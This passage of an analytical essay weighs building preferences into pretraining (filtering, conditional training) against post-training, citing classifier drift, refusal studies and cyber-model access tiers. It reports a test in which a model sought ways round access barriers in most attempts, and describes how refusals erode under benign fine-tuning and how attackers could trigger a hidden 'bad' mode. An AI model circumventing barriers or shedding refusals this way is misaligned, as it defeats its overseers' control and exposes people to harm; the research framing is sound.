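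Some of these changes would not have affected a preference learned in pretraining. Nobody would label web pages by whether a developer's instructions outrank a user's, for example, and none of the changes in the table would have affected a toxicity label like that of Korbak and colleagues. The changes are more likely to affect methods that use pretraining to teach an AI system its character, such as Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents and Minder and colleagues' reflections. A developer who had written such material in 2023 from Anthropic's list of principles would have had to reconsider it in 2026, when Anthropic decided that a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it well in new situations. The premise about change is therefore a strong argument against the newer ways of building in preferences and a fairly weak one against the original method.

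Some preferences also go out of date as models improve. Earlier versions of the Model Spec advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI says its current models learn to do this on their own during reinforcement learning, and in August 2026 it removed guidance for models that do not reason before answering.

Tone changes even faster. In the first five months of 2026, OpenAI announced updates that made various ChatGPT models more measured and reduced their use of caveats, teasers about what might come next, and bullet points. In January it changed one model's default personality just by rewriting the instructions the model receives before a conversation. Developers also want to be able to undo mistakes within days, as OpenAI did in June 2025 when it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected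 an increase in flagged content.

The premise compares how often rules and base models change, so it also depends on how many releases a developer gets out of one pretraining run. Version numbers are not enough to determine this. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 and announced two revisions of the Model Spec. If every new number meant a new base model, base models would be changing faster than the specification and the premise would be false. But a release can also be fresh post-training on an old base. OpenAI states that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3. Touvron and colleagues produced at least five versions of Llama 2-Chat through reinforcement learning, although these were steps towards one release. The Allen Institute got several product lines from one Olmo 3 base. The premise holds in these cases but remains uncertain for the GPT-5 and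 GPT-6 series.

### Different rules for different users

The evidence that different users need different rules is easier to interpret. OpenAI's Model Spec has hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Teenagers get extra protections. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company opened two levels of access for approved computer-security defenders, along with a specialised model. In October it released a version of GPT-6 for approved life-science researchers. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document covers Anthropic's general models and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

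This bears out the premise, but it doesn't follow that each group needs its own training run. The broader of the two security programmes gave defenders access to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT customers were already using. What differed was at least partly who had permission to do what. A model with control tokens can serve different users as well, because a business can simply leave the "good" token out of its prompts. Disagreement between users therefore weighs most heavily against filtering, which no prompt can reverse. (Whether people who moderate content really need a model that has seen a great deal of it is a separate question.)

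### Scores that changed under their users

The tools that produce the scores have been less stable than the rules. Prabhumoye and colleagues labeled their training text with Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released in 2017. By October 2018, its toxicity classifier was in its fifth version. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares that version with the first, which did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". After Jigsaw's work on the problem, the fifth version treated different groups more equally. A base model pretrained on labels from the first version would have kept the error after Jigsaw had reduced it in the classifier.

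Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured a later change in Perspective's scores. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers had first scored with Perspective before September 2020. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity was much the same as in 2018. The set deliberately contains a lot of toxic and borderline text, so a far smaller share of sentences in an ordinary corpus would have changed category. Even so, a developer who labelled a corpus with Perspective in 2020 would have trained the model to treat many passages as toxic that Perspective would no longer have labelled that way in 2023.

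The drift also affected comparisons between models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that had been running for only about six months. Thirteen of the toxicity scores changed, which shifted 24 models in the ranking, though the least toxic models hardly moved. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th place to 23rd even though no one had altered it.

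Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool, and a developer who had built a corpus on Perspective labels could not label new text in the same way after that date. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve a record. They also list faults that users could not easily have discovered. For example, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, which the documentation didn't mention. If that limit applied in 2023, and if Prabhumoye and colleagues sent their 2,000-token passages whole, each label reflected little more than the first hundred or so tokens.

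Detoxify, the classifier Korbak and colleagues used to label toxicity, avoids some of these problems because it is open and anyone can keep a copy of a particular version. But its training data came from three of Jigsaw's public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

### Mistakes about dialect and identity

Errors that consistently affect the same people are a worse problem than drifting scores, and Perspective has a long record of them. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. Later studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs too often, while missing much of the hate directed at marginalised groups. It rated German text as more toxic than comparable text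 in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders can measure these gaps but cannot explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who rated the training comments or what instructions it gave them.

When a developer filters a corpus with such a classifier, the model is never trained on the text that the classifier wrongly flags. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting model understands the affected communities less well and is worse at writing the way they do. Testing the model with the same classifier can't reveal this loss. Google, DeepMind and Cohere have all reported filtering of this kind or close to it.

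Conditional training keeps the text but files it under the wrong label. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a model that someone asks for "good" text:

P(dialect | good) = P(good | dialect) × P(dialect) / P(good)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the sentences in a corpus are in a certain dialect. Other sentences get the "good" label 5 per cent of the time, roughly as in Korbak and colleagues' strict set-up, but dialect sentences get it only 1 per cent of the time. The dialect then makes up 0.4 per cent of the "good" text. A model that follows the "good" label accurately will write in the dialect about a fifth as often as people in the corpus do, although it has learned the dialect and could use it if someone removed the label. This is better than never having learned the dialect, but users of an assistant that always runs with the "good" label would hardly notice the difference.

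Waiting until post-training makes a classifier's bias easier to correct but doesn't remove it, since a developer who uses the same classifier as a reward model will push the model the same way. The history of Perspective suggests that corrections do come. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard take a written policy as input along with the text, so a developer can change the definition of harm without retraining the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition, and that people track versions of these policies no better than they tracked the old models. Still, a developer who labels a few trillion tokens today is betting that no better classifier will appear during the life of the base model.

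### Do the important rules change at all?

A sceptic can point out that most entries in the revision record add or clarify something, and few reverse an earlier rule. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which concerns the rules for customers, describes most of that year's changes as clarifications. Its new section on deceptive campaigns gathers prohibitions already in force elsewhere in the policy. OpenAI's revision of August 2026 included copy edits. Honesty is one of the five values in OpenAI's latest specification and part of what Anthropic means by "broadly ethical", and it is hard to imagine either company dropping it.

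There are also reasons to expect specifications to change slowly. Any large change means renegotiating agreements among many teams, and at OpenAI people from across the company have to approve the final text. The current rules have been used in an enormous number of conversations, so their faults are fairly well known, while new rules would have unfamiliar ones. Businesses write software that relies on what a model will and won't do, and users complain when a familiar model behaves differently. If the core values will stay the same for years anyway, the sceptic says, a developer loses nothing by teaching them from the start of pretraining and leaving rules about tone, teenage users and tool use for later.

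The sceptic is probably right about honesty, and the premise about change gives no reason to keep it out of pretraining. Other core values are less settled than their names suggest. Askell and Carlsmith rank human oversight of AI above broader ethics, but only for the current period of AI development, and they expect some of their present thinking to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". A developer who taught that ranking from the start of pretraining would have trouble removing it. Stickiness is also a reason to keep such values out of pretraining, because if companies already find it hard to revise a document, putting its contents into the weights adds another obstacle when they need to change it.

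### No base model starts from nothing

The other objection is that there is no neutral model to preserve, because any choice of corpus already carries judgements. Llama 2's training text was only lightly filtered, yet about 90 per cent of it was English. Of the documents in which Meta found gendered pronouns, 51 per cent contained "he" or its forms and 28 per cent contained "she" or its forms. Among documents that named a nationality, 69 per cent mentioned "American". A model can learn these leanings without anyone at Meta preferring them, and they become part of the same expensive weights as a deliberate preference would.

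So a developer who waits until post-training to set preferences still gets a model with preferences, which come from the web. Defenders of flexibility can reply that an unbalanced corpus is still easier to work with than one scored by a classifier, because the text by and about smaller groups is there for post-training to build on and hasn't been marked as bad. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about how models learn, and Touvron and colleagues' remark that less filtered models needed fewer safety examples supports it only weakly.

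## The case that post-training is enough

Another possible reason for leaving preferences out of pretraining, besides flexibility, is that they would add too little to justify the effort. On this view, a good base model can already produce the behaviour a developer wants, along with much that nobody wants, and post-training can bring out the desired behaviour.

### Drawing out what the base model already has

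The usual name for this idea is elicitation. Interconnects explains it by comparing the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more from these improvements than from a new chassis. OLMoE Instruct, an earlier Allen Institute model, improved its average score on a set of tests from 35 to 48 between two versions, while most of the pretraining stayed the same. However, the newsletter counts midtraining as post-training, so some of those 13 points may have come from changes to the base model.

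A formula makes the idea more exact. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If such training reached its theoretical optimum, the probability of an answer y to a request x would be

π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where R is the reward for the answer, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model asked for a scam email writes one 95 per cent of the time and declines 5 per cent of the time. If declining earns a reward of 1, writing the email earns 0, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of declining by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model now writes the email about once in 1,200 attempts. An answer that the base model would give once in a trillion attempts gets the same boost and still almost never appears.

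This kind of training works well on behaviour that the base model already shows sometimes. Preferences about content are a favourable case, because the web is full of people declining requests, correcting false claims and keeping their tempers. One risk is that, under the formula, the probability of the scam email never quite reaches zero. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify behaviour that is already there, whereas fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can in principle teach a model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself.

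LIMA proposed an older version of the idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with users. The evidence was that about 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a good assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more data, and the two sides had no agreed measure of "superficial".

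Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer one. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program includes everything a developer has to add to the model, whether training examples, weight changes or a prompt. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. On some tasks, programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance. The smallest model used has 3 billion parameters, which take up about 6 gigabytes at the usual precision, so the addition is tiny by comparison.

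Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore give post-training the substantial job of making abilities already in the model easy to reach. They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, but not refusals. A model that takes little information to adapt may also take little to corrupt.

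Interconnects accepts elicitation but rejects the word "superficial", because reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to reason at length and so raise its scores on many other tests. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a further qualification, reporting that in some models post-training reduced the information available at the point where the answer begins. On that evidence, the hypothesis holds for how the model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole. Neither point much weakens the view that post-training is enough, because if post-training can also create new behaviour or change how a model uses what it represents, it is more powerful than the elicitation account requires.

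### Llama 2-Chat's safety training

Meta's 2023 work on Llama 2-Chat is one of the more detailed public accounts of safety training on a base model that had seen largely unfiltered text. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with the safe answers the model should have given. Touvron and colleagues found that the model quickly learned to write safe answers, often more detailed than the annotators' own, so after a few thousand demonstrations they switched entirely to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that improves on its examples this early was probably drawing on something it had already learned, as the elicitation account would predict.

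They also tested how much safety data the model needed by training six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data rose, the average safety score improved greatly and the very worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

Training on the safety data made the model refuse more harmless prompts. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of a set of 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

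The safety and helpfulness scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they share a weakness with the 2023 toxicity experiments, in which the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results. Red-teaming gave a more independent check. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the average number of prompts per hour that each expert found to draw a bad answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. That is a large improvement, but each expert could still draw out a bad answer about once every two hours.

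These results show that post-training alone can do a lot for a model with no deliberate preferences in its pretraining. But every version in the experiment started from the same base model. To find out whether early preferences would have added anything, Meta would have needed to apply the same post-training to a second base model pretrained with them. The comparison by Korbak and colleagues does not answer this question, since it used very small models and no reinforcement learning.

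### What post-training takes and achieves now

Early versions of the argument relied on models needing little post-training, a premise undermined by the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3 and Beam. Much of that compute goes into reasoning, maths and code, so the totals overstate the compute needed to teach a model its preferences. Still, post-training on this scale has far more opportunity to change behaviour than the brief fine-tuning runs of 2023 had. This supports the claim that post-training is enough, though it weakens the claim that post-training makes only minor final adjustments.

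Developers rarely say which stage of training produced which improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an exception, stating that the company built new protections for users under 18 into post-training. On difficult cases taken from real conversations, Astra then did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra is also a more capable model than Sol, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement.

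Astra's other safety gains are harder to attribute to post-training specifically, because OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra covered every stage of training. In one test, a model met a barrier during a work task, such as an error message denying it access, and was supposed to respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of attempts, and Astra did so in 19 per cent.

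### One model, several refusal limits

If post-training is enough, a developer should be able to give different users different rules without training a second base model. OpenAI's models for computer security are a good test, because the same request can come from an attacker or from someone testing a system's defenses.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer automatic blocks, so it would write a demonstration attack for a published software flaw. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also run such an attack against a live target for authorised testing. This version came out two weeks after GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much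 more capable.

The next version came with numbers. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the two complete requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several attacks together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders, without the outside filters | 2.0% |
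| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around Sol made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself refused them. These users therefore needed different weights as well as permission, and OpenAI produced those weights through further training. OpenAI does not name the training stage or its cost, but it started from a model it had already released, so it evidently did not have to repeat pretraining. The test is OpenAI's own, and the training also aimed to improve the model's skill at some security tasks. Even so, the rise from 1.5 to 95 per cent must come mostly from the model refusing less, since Sol was already very good at this kind of work.

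The changes can also run in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, describes a successor trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests than usual from users it flags as a possible high risk. A single set of weights therefore has two refusal limits, and presumably some signal in the input selects between them. This is close to what a control token does, but the model learned it without anyone having to label trillions of tokens of web text.

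### How easily refusals weaken

OpenAI easily turned a model that refused nearly everything into one that refused almost nothing. That ease is also the main objection to relying on post-training, because anyone else who has the weights can also remove refusals with further training, and it can happen by accident.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often such accidents happen. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five ordinary datasets not meant to teach anything harmful. Most runs used 1,600 examples and changed only a small set of added weights. They then asked each model for help with harmful things and counted how often it complied.

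Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 per cent of the requests before fine-tuning, and with between 34 and 59 per cent after light training on general or coding instructions. When the researchers updated all its weights on the same kinds of data, it complied with 84 per cent. In the runs they tracked, about two-fifths of the eventual rise had typically happened after 200 examples.

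The type of data made a large difference. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, although the maths problems weakened them in one model, OLMo-2-13B. General instructions weakened refusals the most, perhaps because they consist of one request after another that the model learns to fulfil.

Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it worked as well as it had on the original models, even in models that went on to help with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the same kind of classifier missed a median of 39 per cent of the harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. Fine-tuning had preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless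 requests but weakened its connection to refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side, and that this explains why refusals are easy to lose but possible to recover.

This fits the elicitation account rather well. If post-training mainly connects a distinction the model can already make to the right response, it can work quickly, and later training can undo it quickly. Someone who thinks post-training is enough can add that repairing the damage should also take little training. But the finding only indirectly supports fixing preferences early, because Cao and colleagues did not include a matched model that had learned to refuse during pretraining, and its refusals might have weakened just as much.

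In practice, most people never get to fine-tune a model such as GPT-6 Astra. They send it text through a service, while OpenAI keeps the weights, encrypts the saved copies and restricts access to them. Outsiders with the weights could strip out the model's refusals, but for a hosted model like this, that matters mainly if somebody steals the weights.

The reply does not cover models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 2. It only partly covers hosted models, because some providers will fine-tune a model on a customer's data. Cao and colleagues designed their experiment around this situation. A provider that checked these five datasets for harmful examples would find none, so it would have to retest the model's refusals after every fine-tuning run. The developer's own later training carries the same risk, though the developer has every opportunity to notice.

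### How to tell the two views apart

The flexibility argument and the claim that post-training is enough both lead to a base model without built-in preferences, so the absence of early preferences isn't evidence for one over the other. A developer whose only objection is lost flexibility already expects early preferences to help, and should accept any that are stable and easy to revise, such as a rule against helping to make nerve agents, taught during midtraining. A developer who thinks post-training is enough should decline even that rule until someone shows that it improves models that have been through full post-training.

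| Proposed early preference | If flexibility is the obstacle | If post-training is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and cheap to revise, with no gain yet shown in finished models | Accept | Decline |
| Likely to change and expensive to revise, with a clear gain in finished models | Decline | Accept |

Both views support fixing a preference during pretraining when it is stable and has a proven gain, and both oppose it when the preference is changeable and has no proven gain. Developers' choices therefore help distinguish the views only when a preference is stable but has no proven gain, or is changeable but has one. An easier way to revise preferences in a base model would provide a natural experiment, since fixing them during pretraining should become more common if inflexibility was the obstacle and change little if the benefit was missing.

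The two views also imply different first adopters of early preferences. The flexibility argument applies most strongly to developers who publish their weights, because their users are the most varied. But these developers also face the greatest risk from later fine-tuning. If early preferences turn out to survive fine-tuning better than those added in post-training, post-training will stop being enough for them sooner than for companies with hosted models. Early adoption by publishers of open weights would therefore suggest that the obstacle had been the lack of a benefit rather than the loss of flexibility.

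Little of this evidence is public. Meta left Llama 2's text largely unfiltered partly for flexibility, but its remark about easier safety tuning is closer to the other view. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributed Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI hosts its models and does a great deal of post-training, yet it evidently saw some use in changing pretraining as well. This counts against the strongest claim, that post-training is enough for everything. OpenAI does not say what it changed in the data or how much that contributed. If it first tested the change in finished models and found a gain, a careful believer in post-training would have done the same.

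## What conditional training fixes in the weights and what a change costs

The flexibility argument rests on the assumption that pretraining on scored text puts a judgement into the weights, where it is expensive to replace. This is true of filtering, because a developer cannot recover text that was left out of training. But conditional training keeps all the text, and in theory a developer can remove the labels afterwards.

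### Recovering the neutral model

Take a text x that is one sentence long. Its probability is a weighted sum over the two control tokens:

π(x) = π(good) × π(x | good) + π(bad) × π(x | bad)

An ordinary base model learns the left side of the equation. Conditional training teaches everything on the right side, because its objective covers the control tokens as well as the sentences. If the model learned all of it perfectly, the sum would equal the prediction of a perfect ordinary model trained on the same text, so an ideal conditional model still contains the ordinary one.

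With a label before every sentence, a page of twenty sentences has about a million possible label sequences, and the full sum covers all of them. The developer can generate text without computing that sum by letting the model write each label and then its sentence, and deleting the labels afterwards. In the heated forum thread from the earlier example, the model would write "bad" 60 per cent of the time and follow it with an insult in half of those cases, which reproduces the ordinary model's rate of about 30 per cent.

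Castillo and colleagues use a version of this procedure. Their model has an extra output that predicts which of its 844 features the next stretch of text will have, and when nobody is steering, the model generates text from these predictions. It picks the most likely and least likely features, on average about a dozen of each, rather than drawing a complete set at random, so the result only approximates the neutral distribution.

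The 2023 experiments did not test whether a model can recover the neutral distribution. Korbak and colleagues always blocked the "bad" token when sampling, so none of their models sampled freely between the labels. A real model that had learned the label frequencies poorly would also recover the neutral distribution poorly.

### What the "bad" mode contains

The same equation gives a rough idea of how a conditional model behaves when someone asks it for "bad" text. In the toxicity experiment, about 5 per cent of sentences counted as "good", and average toxicity was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional model in "good" mode. If these were the two sides of one ideal model, the average in "bad" mode would be

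(0.0141 − 0.05 × 0.0011) / 0.95 ≈ 0.0148

This is only 5 per cent above the ordinary model's figure. With a threshold this strict, the "bad" mode is close to an ordinary base model, so a developer could get nearly neutral text by asking for "bad".

The calculation is only an illustration, because the two averages come from separate models and Detoxify scored whole samples, while the labels applied to individual sentences. The "good" mode was also imperfect. Training sentences with that label scored about 0.00056 or less, but the model's samples in that mode averaged twice that, probably in part because only the start of each sample carried a label.

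A different threshold would give a very different "bad" mode. Suppose the developer had labelled only the worst 5 per cent of sentences "bad", and the other 95 per cent averaged 0.001 (an invented figure). The "bad" mode would then average about 0.26, almost nineteen times the ordinary rate. The neutral model could still be recovered from the mixture, but one of its two modes would now specialise in abuse.

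### What stays fixed

Conditional training keeps the text but fixes the developer's threshold in the weights. Each sentence is labeled only good or bad, and the strict threshold gave "Everyone from that village is an idiot" the same label as "The council meets again on Tuesday". If the developer later decides that only sentences with a toxicity of 0.5 or more are a problem, the model has no label for that group. Changing the proportions of the two modes doesn't help much. An equal mixture would have an average toxicity of about 0.008, but it would still write the insults that the new rule is meant to exclude, about half as often as an ordinary model does.

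The developer can therefore drop the old rule without further training, but changing its threshold requires more. The developer also has to choose the threshold before seeing its effect. Korbak and colleagues trained models with several thresholds and kept the one that gave the best results. This was practical with 124 million parameters, but it wouldn't be for a model that takes a month to pretrain.

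Training also builds the classifier's errors into the weights. If the classifier wrongly marked a dialect, the self-labelling procedure can restore that dialect to its natural frequency, but it also restores the insults.

### Text without a label

The model's behaviour without a label also depends on how it was trained. Korbak and colleagues left 1 per cent of sentences unlabelled so that the model would be familiar with plain text, and this barely worsened toxicity or the other preference scores.

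However, the unlabelled sentences were scattered at random among labelled ones. A page of twenty sentences had a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of containing no labels, so a user who typed a few paragraphs without labels would still be giving the model a kind of input that was practically absent from its training data.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, use a more thorough remedy. Their method, MeCo, puts the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of pretraining and leaves it out for the last 10 per cent. They trained models of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens in four ways and tested them without any website names:

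| Training data | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No website names | 55.7 |
| Website names throughout | 50.3 |
| 90 per cent with names and 10 per cent without, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Names for the first 90 per cent, none for the last 10 per cent | 56.7 |

Training with names throughout lowered the score by more than five points, but a final phase without names more than made up for the loss. The MeCo model matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more data (240 billion tokens).

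MeCo leaves the website names out of the training objective, so the model learns what follows each name but not how often each name occurs. It therefore could not recover the neutral distribution by generating website names itself. The unmarked phase, which is the last tenth of training, teaches that distribution directly, so it matters more here than it would in the 2023 method.

The final phase also left the model steerable. When English Wikipedia's name was placed before the prompt, the MeCo model's average toxicity was well below that of an ordinary model given the same prompt. Adding the name of a trivia site raised the MeCo model's score on a test of common-sense questions from 54.7 to 60.9, while adding the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once and did not study the effect of post-training. Still,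 their results suggest that a developer can set the default behaviour late in pretraining and still use labels to steer the model.

Conditional training may still leave a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this in models trained with metadata on artificial languages, whose hidden structure the researchers knew exactly. The models caught up when prompts were longer. If natural language behaves the same way, a conditional model is most likely to fall behind an ordinary one on short requests without a label.

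### Verdicts and descriptions

Gao and colleagues also replaced each website name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average score stayed at 56.7. Labels evidently help the model by grouping documents that belong together, even if the labels mean nothing. At least for general ability, a label doesn't have to express a judgement to be useful.

This matters for flexibility because a description can outlast a rule. "Bad" records a verdict, and when the developer changes its mind the label is simply wrong. "Contains slurs" records something about the text, and a new rule can treat slurs differently without making the label false. Suppose that each sentence carries a set of descriptions d, such as "contains a slur", "insults a group" or "quotes someone else", and that a rule allows a certain collection A of these sets. The text that the rule allows has the distribution

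π(x | allowed) = Σ π(d) π(x | d) / Σ π(d)

where both sums run over the sets in A. A new rule changes which terms belong in the sums, but the probabilities in them, which are what the weights hold, stay the same. A children's tutor could exclude all insults, and a historian's assistant could allow them inside quotations. The same base model would serve both.

Castillo and colleagues' 844 labels are descriptions of this kind. Each has an explanation in plain English, and a small added network converts a one-sentence request into a combination of labels. The conversion is still rough. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the network's output scored 0.41 against combinations derived from example texts, while looking up the labels with the closest wording scored 0.03.

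Descriptive labels have limits too. Someone still has to decide what counts as a slur, and a classifier that wrongly flags reclaimed slurs will do so under either kind of label. A later rule can use only the distinctions that someone labelled. A developer choosing a handful of descriptions in 2023 would probably not have included one for emotional reliance on a chatbot, which OpenAI's Model Spec has covered since 2025. A large, general set of labels makes such gaps less likely.

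Numerical scores are another way to avoid fixing a toxicity threshold during pretraining, since a model trained on labels such as "toxicity: 0.1" and "toxicity: 0.6" can follow a threshold chosen later. But in the NVIDIA group's side experiment, raw scores steered the model much less well than two fixed values.

Maini and colleagues' tag judges text cautiously, as "potentially unsafe content". They insert it at random points in flagged passages, in numbers equal to 5 per cent of the passage's length, and never in safe text. Untagged text is therefore normal for the model, which avoids most of the difficulty with missing labels. But the line between safe and unsafe is as fixed as it is with the labels "good" and "bad".

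### The hazard of a usable "bad" mode

A model that can produce unwanted text on request is useful to a developer who may change the rules, but also to anyone who wants that text. One of the 2023 paper's authors has said that the models tended to write toxic text when given the "bad" token. With the strict threshold, releasing such a model is not much worse than releasing an ordinary base model. If the "bad" label were reserved for the worst sentences, a user could get with a single token what would otherwise take a carefully designed attack.

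One proposal is to delete the "bad" token from the vocabulary before releasing the model, along with its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. Users could then no longer type it. A stronger version would also block the corresponding direction in the model's internal activity, so that other inputs could not easily imitate the token.

Deletion would stop casual misuse, but probably not someone who has the weights. The rest of the network still holds whatever it learned to do after "bad", and an attacker could search for an embedding that triggers it. In a similar search, Castillo and colleagues optimised four artificial tokens, not restricted to real words, to make steered models ignore their steering. Models steered by ordinary prompts kept about half of the intended effect or less. Finding a replacement for one missing token seems no harder than that. An attacker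 may not even need the search, since a few toxic sentences in the prompt make further toxic text likely.

Deleting the "bad" token also gives up part of the flexibility that conditional training was supposed to keep. Without it, the model cannot write its own labels in the right proportions, so that method no longer recovers the neutral distribution. A company that publishes its weights would have to choose between safety and flexibility for its users, although it could keep a complete copy for itself. A company that hosts its model can keep the token and refuse to accept it from users. Castillo and colleagues' separate control channel is a more elaborate form of the same protection. They concede that an attacker might still influence the features the model predicts for itself, but expect this to require access to the weights.

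### What a change of rule costs

A developer who needs new labels in the weights has to score the text again and train on it again. The costs of these two steps differ by a factor of thousands.

Take a base model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning those that take part in processing each token, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a network needs about two operations per parameter to read a token, one multiplication and one addition. Training on the token takes about six, because working out how to adjust the weights takes twice as much computing as reading. A classifier with 124 million parameters, the size of Detoxify, could then score the whole corpus with

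2 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ operations

while pretraining takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 2,400 times as many. The table adds two partial reruns. The last column converts operations into GPU-hours at the average speed implied by the figures for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, and is only approximate.

| Change | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours |
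|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the existing model for a different label | None | None | None |
| Score the whole corpus again | 15 trillion | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 |
| Repeat the last 1 per cent of pretraining | 150 billion | 9 × 10²² | 90,000 |
| Repeat the last 10 per cent | 1.5 trillion | 9 × 10²³ | 900,000 |
| Repeat all of it | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 million |

On 10,000 GPUs, scoring the data to produce labels would take about twenty minutes, while fully retraining the model would take more than five weeks. Repeating only the last 1 per cent of training would take about nine hours, so the time needed for a change depends largely on whether labels introduced that late work as well as early ones.

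Labelling takes little compute only if the scorer is small compared with the model. By the same rule of thumb, a scorer with n parameters uses n/3N as much compute as pretraining a model with N parameters. Korbak and colleagues describe the added compute as low because a reward model can be much smaller than the model in training and can run at reduced precision. In their own toxicity experiment, though, the two were the same size, so scoring would have taken about a third as much compute as pretraining. Gao and colleagues tried having an 8-billion-parameter model write a topic for each document, which took roughly as much compute as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Castillo and colleagues kept labelling to 5 to 10 per cent of their compute only because they reused the same text nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about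 half as much compute as pretraining.

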